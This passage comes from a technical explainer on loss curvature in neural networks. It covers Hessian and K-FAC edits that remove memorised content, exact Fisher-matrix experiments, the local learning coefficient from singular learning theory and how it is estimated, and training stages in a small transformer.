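| Mislabelled images given their wrong training label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
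| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The two edits removed the wrong labels equally well, but the K-FAC edit recovered more of the true ones and improved accuracy on new images. The network could not have learned the true labels by memorising the training labels, so the edit must have exposed general knowledge that the memorised labels had overridden.

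### Does flat mean memorised?

Even if recitation depends on flat directions, a flat direction does not necessarily store memorised content, because averaging lowers the curvature of any direction that few examples use. If a direction used by a general method for addition has curvature 100 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.1, the same as for the private direction of the memorised example above.

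The loss of arithmetic therefore does not show that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat components could instead contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms. Rarity could also explain their results for facts. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives, among the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78% relative to the original model's accuracy, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds barely changed.

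Recomputing $A$ and $G$ from text full of arithmetic could separate the explanations. If the model adds numbers with a shared method, that method's curvature should rise and the edit should leave it intact. If the model instead stores each sum separately, the curvature of each stored sum should rise much less.

*CrispEdit* (2026) also relies on K-FAC, but it uses flat directions to add new facts rather than to delete recitation. It restricts changes to these low-curvature directions so that the language model's other abilities stay intact. Both uses can work if flat directions are flat because few inputs depend on them.

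Merullo and colleagues also needed more than curvature to locate the memorised text. Their paper says that they used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, says that they used the same data to decide how aggressively to edit. It calls the method "not yet mature" and expresses hope that dataset statistics will eventually be enough to choose the settings.

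The flatness of the whole network is even less informative. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where they often memorise the training examples long before they learn the rule. SAM made the networks substantially flatter, but without weight decay they kept memorising. Adding SAM to weight decay made them generalise up to four times faster, measured in epochs.

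### A test with exact curvature

K-FAC's approximation could create or hide a separation between memorised and general content. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided the approximation by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier, ResNet-20. They then kept only the part of the layer's weights that lay along the top eigenvectors.

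In the first experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10. Keeping about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to about 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cut-off separated them.

The second experiment gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. The result now depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. With correctly labelled images only, the top eigenvectors of the whole network favoured the true task over the wrong labels. With a sample of the full training set, this separation disappeared for the whole network and weakened in one of the later layers. A user would therefore need a trusted sample, which may be hard to get when the labels are in doubt.

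The spectrum did not identify the mislabelled images either. Noise images contributed mainly to the bottom of the first layer's spectrum, as expected from the dilution argument, but mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout. This may be because a mislabelled photo of a dog still contains the same kinds of edges and textures as other photos.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. With prolonged training, the models memorised the rules in their training set and became worse at new ones. Removing flat components from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance, but removing them from an attention layer made the model worse.

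#### When a useful feature looks like noise

A linear model in the same paper shows how such an edit can remove useful information. The model has some useful features and $d$ noise features, each with variance 1. Let $N$ be the number of training examples minus the number of useful features. A useful feature stands out from the noise in the spectrum only if its variance exceeds

$$1+\sqrt{d/N}.$$

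With $d=100$ and $N=400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with variance 1.4 varies more than any noise feature, but the eigenvectors mix it with the noise features, so removing the noise also removes part of the useful feature. More data lowers the threshold, to 1.1 when $N=10{,}000$. When few labels were wrong, the model predicted best with nothing removed.

These experiments support Merullo and colleagues' main finding in some layers and for some kinds of memorisation. They do not test it at the scale of a large language model, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation between layers may change in larger networks.

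### What the steepest directions encode

The top of the spectrum is easier to interpret, at least in small classifiers, where the outliers are related to the classes. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* computed exact weight Hessians for networks trained on two-dimensional points, iris flower measurements and a few classes of MNIST digits. For each input, it compared the top eigenvectors with the gradient that would strengthen the network's current prediction.

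Near a decision boundary, this gradient aligned almost perfectly with one of the top eigenvectors, and the alignment changed sign across the boundary. In a one-dimensional example with two boundary points, the spectrum had two outliers, and each outlier's eigenvector corresponded to one of the points. Moving the weights along a top eigenvector therefore shifts a particular section of the boundary. This fits the formula for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which gives uncertain predictions the most weight.

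More complex decision boundaries involved more eigenvectors. On one dataset with three classes, the training gradients aligned with 5.5% of the eigenvectors after normal training. Networks that started from weights fitted to random labels generalised worse, and their training gradients aligned with 15.6% of the eigenvectors.

This seems to put signs of poor generalisation at the top of the spectrum, whereas Merullo and colleagues found memorised text at the bottom. Dataset size could explain the difference. In the dilution example, a private direction with curvature 100 averages 0.1 over 1,000 examples. Over ten examples it averages 10, which would make it steeper than the shared direction. Nobody has tested this explanation. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* leaves open whether memorised examples align with the eigenvectors differently from other examples.

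The number of aligned eigenvectors is also only a limited guide to what a network has learned. Two networks trained on a two-class checkerboard had similar counts, but one learned a nearly straight boundary close to the data, while the other learned a more winding boundary with a wider margin and generalised better.

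## What does the Hessian miss about the shape of the loss?

The Hessian misses everything about the loss beyond second order. This matters most along directions with near-zero eigenvalues, which are the majority in a trained network. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, supplies some of the missing information, but in practice estimates of it can depend heavily on the Hessian's eigenvalues.

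### Flat to second order

At $w=0$, the loss $w^2$ has a second derivative of 2, while the loss $w^4$ has a second derivative of $12w^2 = 0$. A constant loss also has a second derivative of zero, so we cannot use the Hessian there to distinguish it from $w^4$.

The losses $w^2$, $w^4$ and a constant differ in the range of weights that keep the loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$. The range has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ for $w^2$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ for $w^4$. Cutting the tolerance 10,000-fold therefore shrinks the range 100-fold for $w^2$, tenfold for $w^4$, and not at all for a constant loss.

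A nonzero second derivative can also be misleading, because the quadratic approximation may be accurate only so close to the minimum that the loss barely changes. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example $L=c^2w^2+w^4$. If $c=0.1$, the quadratic term is the larger one only while $|w|<0.1$, where the loss is below 0.0002. At $w=1$ the loss is 1.01, but the quadratic approximation gives 0.01.

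### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this shrinking range into a measure for networks with many weights. Take a small ball around a minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx C\,\epsilon^{\Lambda}\,\big(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{k-1}.$$

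The exponent $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Papers usually write it $\lambda$, but here $\lambda$ denotes eigenvalues. The whole number $k$, called the multiplicity, is often 1, and then the logarithm disappears. The loss in this definition is the population loss, averaged over the data distribution instead of the training set.

If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, the low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$. With $n$ weights its volume is proportional to

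$$\frac{\epsilon^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n}}.$$

Each direction with nonzero curvature adds ½ to the exponent $\Lambda$, and the size of its eigenvalue affects only the constant $C$. A direction along which the loss is exactly constant adds nothing. If every direction is one of these two kinds, $\Lambda$ is half the Hessian's rank.

The table shows where that rule holds and where it fails. Several examples come from Lau and colleagues and from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

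| Loss near the origin | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Half the Hessian's rank | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $100w_1^2+100w_2^2$ | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The top two rows differ a hundredfold in curvature but have the same coefficient. A low $\Lambda$ therefore means that the low-loss region shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, not that the minimum is flat in the sense of having a small largest eigenvalue or trace. Lau and colleagues also describe $\Lambda$ in terms of description length, the idea behind Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minima. In these terms, halving a small tolerance adds about $\Lambda$ bits to the number needed to specify the weights.

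#### A cross of solutions

The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ arises, up to a factor of ½, if the two-weight network has the target $y=0$ instead of $y=1$. Its minima form a cross, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. At the centre all second derivatives vanish, so the quadratic approximation predicts zero loss everywhere. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, that would be an area of 4. The area with loss below $\epsilon$ is in fact

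$$4\sqrt\epsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\Big),$$

which is 0.22 for $\epsilon=0.0001$. The exponent is ½ and the multiplicity is 2.

Each weight can change without changing the loss only while the other stays at zero. The Hessian at the centre has two flat directions, but it doesn't show that moving along one removes the other. Away from the centre, for instance at $(1,0)$, the Hessian has rank 1 and $\Lambda$ is again ½.

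#### Which changes of weights leave it alone?

A smooth, invertible change of weights changes volumes near the minimum by a bounded factor, which alters $C$ but not the exponent. In the original two-weight network, $\Lambda$ is ½ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, even though $\lambda_{\max}$ is 50 times as large at the second point.

The coefficient still depends on how a model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues give the example $f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Near $w=0$, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error grows as $w^{16}$ and $\Lambda$ is only 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the simple function. A function with a low coefficient is therefore easy for this model to specify, but it may not be simple.

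### An upper limit on the Hessian's rank

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of the population loss

$$\mathrm{rank}(H)\le2\Lambda,$$

provided the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The proof uses a change of coordinates that splits the loss, measured from its minimum, into $\lVert u\rVert^2+r(v)$. The coordinates $u$, one for each positive eigenvalue, carry all the second-order behaviour. The remainder $r$ is never negative and has a zero Hessian. Dropping $r$ can only enlarge the low-loss region and so cannot raise the exponent, and what is left has an exponent of half the rank.

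The difference $2\Lambda-\mathrm{rank}(H)$ therefore measures what higher-order terms add. Muta and Imaizumi analyze a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs whose target is a rank-1 matrix. The table compares three of its perfect solutions. The Hessian ranks follow from the ranks of the two weight matrices.

| Rank of first and second weight matrix | $2\Lambda$ | Rank of $H$ |
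|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 and 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 and 1 | 14 | 12 |

All three solutions compute the same function and have the same test error, yet the coefficient $\Lambda$ ranges from 7 to 10.5. $\Lambda$ is unaffected by the rescalings that make $\lambda_{\max}$ unreliable, but like $\lambda_{\max}$ it depends on more than the function.

Muta and Imaizumi also derive a bound on the generalisation gap that grows with $\sqrt{\Lambda}$. This bound is no reason to prefer $\Lambda$ to the Hessian's rank, because they first derive a bound from the rank and then replace the rank with the larger number $2\Lambda$. For the last solution in the table, the rank gives the tighter bound.

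In small networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly below twice the estimated coefficient. The inequality doesn't cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink, and the results for those networks did not clearly support it.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained network and record how much the loss rises on average. To see why this works, draw weights with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(w)}$, where the loss is zero at the minimum and $t$ is large. If the volume follows $\epsilon^\Lambda$, the normalising constant $Z(t)=\int e^{-tL}\,dw$ is proportional to $t^{-\Lambda}$, and

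$$\mathbb{E}[L]=-\frac{d}{dt}\ln Z(t)=\frac{\Lambda}{t}.$$

Multiplying the average loss by $t$ returns the coefficient. For $w^2$ the product is ½ and for $w^4$ it is ¼.

Lau and colleagues set $t=n/\ln n$, where $n$ is now the number of training examples, and subtract the loss at the trained weights $w^*$. Each sampling step has three parts:

1. Move the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, scaled by $t$.
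2. Pull them back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$, so that they stay near the solution under study.
3. Add random noise, whose variance equals the step size.

After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the batch losses. The method needs only first derivatives.

#### What the estimate depends on

The pull towards $w^*$ changes what the estimate counts. Along a direction with curvature $h$ and no higher-order terms, the sampled weight has variance $1/(th+\gamma)$, so the direction contributes

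$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/t}$$

instead of ½. Added over all directions, this is half the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues use, with $\mu=\gamma/t$. In a purely quadratic valley the estimate is therefore a soft count of Hessian eigenvalues.

The length of the run also matters. Lau and colleagues used 3,000 steps with a step size of $2\times10^{-7}$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 50,000 training images give $t\approx4{,}600$. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature $h$ needs about $1{,}100/h$ steps to settle, or 1,100 steps for a curvature of 1 and 110,000 for a curvature of 0.01. These runs would therefore mostly have detected directions with curvature above about 0.3.

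Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable. The strength of the pull toward the starting point also matters. A weak pull lets the weights move to a solution with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, while a strong one outweighs the loss. They recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

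#### Tests on known and unknown values

Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked on deep linear networks, where theory gives the exact value. The estimates were accurate for networks with 1,000 to 100 million weights, although the largest network needed five times as many steps as the smallest, with a step size 25 times smaller. Linear networks are a relatively easy test because they have exactly flat directions where nonlinear networks have many tiny eigenvalues, which the sampler may count only in part.

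The coefficient's true value is unknown for the ResNet-18, so its estimates are only meaningful when compared between runs with the same sampling settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimate, but it raised the Hessian's curvature in Granziol's experiments. As with sharpness, the training settings could affect the coefficient and the accuracy separately.

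### Stages in a small transformer

Singular learning theory gives a reason to track the coefficient during training. Bayesian learning scores every setting of the weights by how well it explains $n$ examples, and the region with the lowest value of $nL+\Lambda\ln n$ dominates, where $L$ is the region's loss and $\Lambda$ is its coefficient. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20. The first, simpler region dominates up to about 14,000 examples, and then the more accurate one abruptly takes over. Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning.

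They trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context regression. Each input sequence contains pairs $(x,y)$ generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model must infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
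|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the context |
| 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the context |
| 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | Both changes continued, and the shrinking spread to earlier normalisation layers |
| After 320,000 | No significant change found |

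The estimated coefficient fell during the third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it fell partly because the vanishing normalisation weights leave the output insensitive to many other weights.

For comparison, they computed the trace and the largest eigenvalues with PyHessian on 1,024 samples. These measures showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the coefficient rose together at first, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the coefficient kept rising. Both then fell early in the third stage, until curvature began rising again at about step 120,000.

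#### Did the Hessian fail?

The score of four to one overstates the difference. The boundaries were taken from the coefficient's own curve, so the coefficient necessarily detects all four. Two of them are also clearly visible in the loss. A fairer comparison would define the boundaries by changes in the model's behaviour or structure and test which measure detects them. It would also check whether anything happened in the model at step 20,000, where the curvature changed direction but the coefficient did not.

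The coefficient's boundaries have independent support, because most of the stages line up with recognisable changes and the same five stages appeared with five random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with three million weights. It learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then formed the attention heads that continue repeated text.

The comparison also covered only two summaries of the Hessian, the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Both depend mainly on the steepest directions, while the coefficient gives a steep direction no more weight than a mildly curved one. We should therefore expect them to disagree with the coefficient even if the loss is perfectly quadratic.

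The Hessian may already contain this information. In the regression experiments, the sampler weighted the loss gradient and the pull towards the checkpoint equally, so $\mu=1$. In the quadratic approximation, the estimate is then half the soft rank, which mostly reflects how many eigenvalues are above about 1. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature could compute the same quantity from the spectral density at each checkpoint. If it showed all four boundaries, higher-order flatness would not be needed to explain them, but missing some would be good evidence that the Hessian lacks something important.

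It is also unclear what the estimate means in the middle of training, because the coefficient is defined only at a minimum and most checkpoints aren't at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values with a strong enough pull toward the checkpoint, but they describe the theoretical explanation as an open problem.

The estimate took 50,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, in ten runs of 5,000. The paper argues that sampling scales better than computing the full Hessian, but estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue from a few hundred Hessian-vector products would usually take far less computation.

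### Using flat directions to find a network's parts

Bushnaq and colleagues want to use flat directions to understand how a network works. If many settings of the weights compute the same function, the weights that training found are partly arbitrary, which may hide the structure that matters. They propose finding and removing the sources of this freedom.

They describe three sources of flat directions in ordinary feedforward networks. The simplest is redundancy among a layer's activations. If two neurons always have equal activations on the data, a neuron in the next layer that weights them 3 and 5 gives the same output as one that weights them 4 and 4. With 100 neurons in the next layer, this creates 100 flat directions.

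The same can happen with the gradients that flow back to a layer, although those directions may be flat only to second order. The third source is a group of ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same examples. Such a group acts as a linear layer, so mixing its incoming weights leaves the loss unchanged as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. A group of three independent units has nine flat directions, three of which are rescalings of single units.

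#### Why separate modules might be favoured

Their argument about modules builds on the cross-shaped loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, where flat directions interfere with each other and leave less freedom than the Hessian suggests. If two parts of a network don't interact, moving along a flat direction in one part cannot affect the flat directions in the other. Other things being equal, a network made of separate modules should therefore have a lower coefficient, and a learning process that favours low coefficients should favour modules.

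Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that other things may not be equal, because networks without modules could be far more common among good solutions, and that they haven't accounted for changes to the connections between modules.

The argument leads to a rule for dividing a network into modules, which is to minimise the total coupling between them. At a loss tolerance $\epsilon$, connections weaker than $\sqrt\epsilon$ count as absent, and a stronger connection of strength $s$ adds $\log(s/\sqrt\epsilon)$ to the total. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the cut-off is 0.01. Two independent connections of strength 0.1, each ten times the cut-off, therefore couple the modules as much as one connection of strength 1, which is 100 times the cut-off.

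#### From the theory to a tool

Their practical proposal, the interaction basis, describes each layer's activations in new coordinates that leave out directions in which the activations never vary or never affect the output. To find these directions, it approximates the Hessian by multiplying averages over activations by averages over gradients, much as K-FAC does. It therefore removes only degeneracy that second derivatives can reveal. The method does not use the higher-order flatness that distinguishes $\Lambda$ from the Hessian's rank, although that flatness motivates the theory.

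Bushnaq and colleagues support the proposal with derivations and toy losses, and leave the tests of the interaction basis to a companion paper. Their claim that the new coordinates are easier to interpret is a conjecture. Related work cited by Hoogland and colleagues estimates the coefficient separately for parts of a network and for different kinds of data, to look for structure.

Choosing the tolerance is a problem for any such method, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it open. If the tolerance is too high, the method could discard useful computation as noise, much as deleting low-curvature components from a language model damaged its arithmetic. One test would be to train a network on two unrelated tasks with separate inputs, with one task rare in the data, and see whether the method recovers both modules or deletes the one for the rare task.
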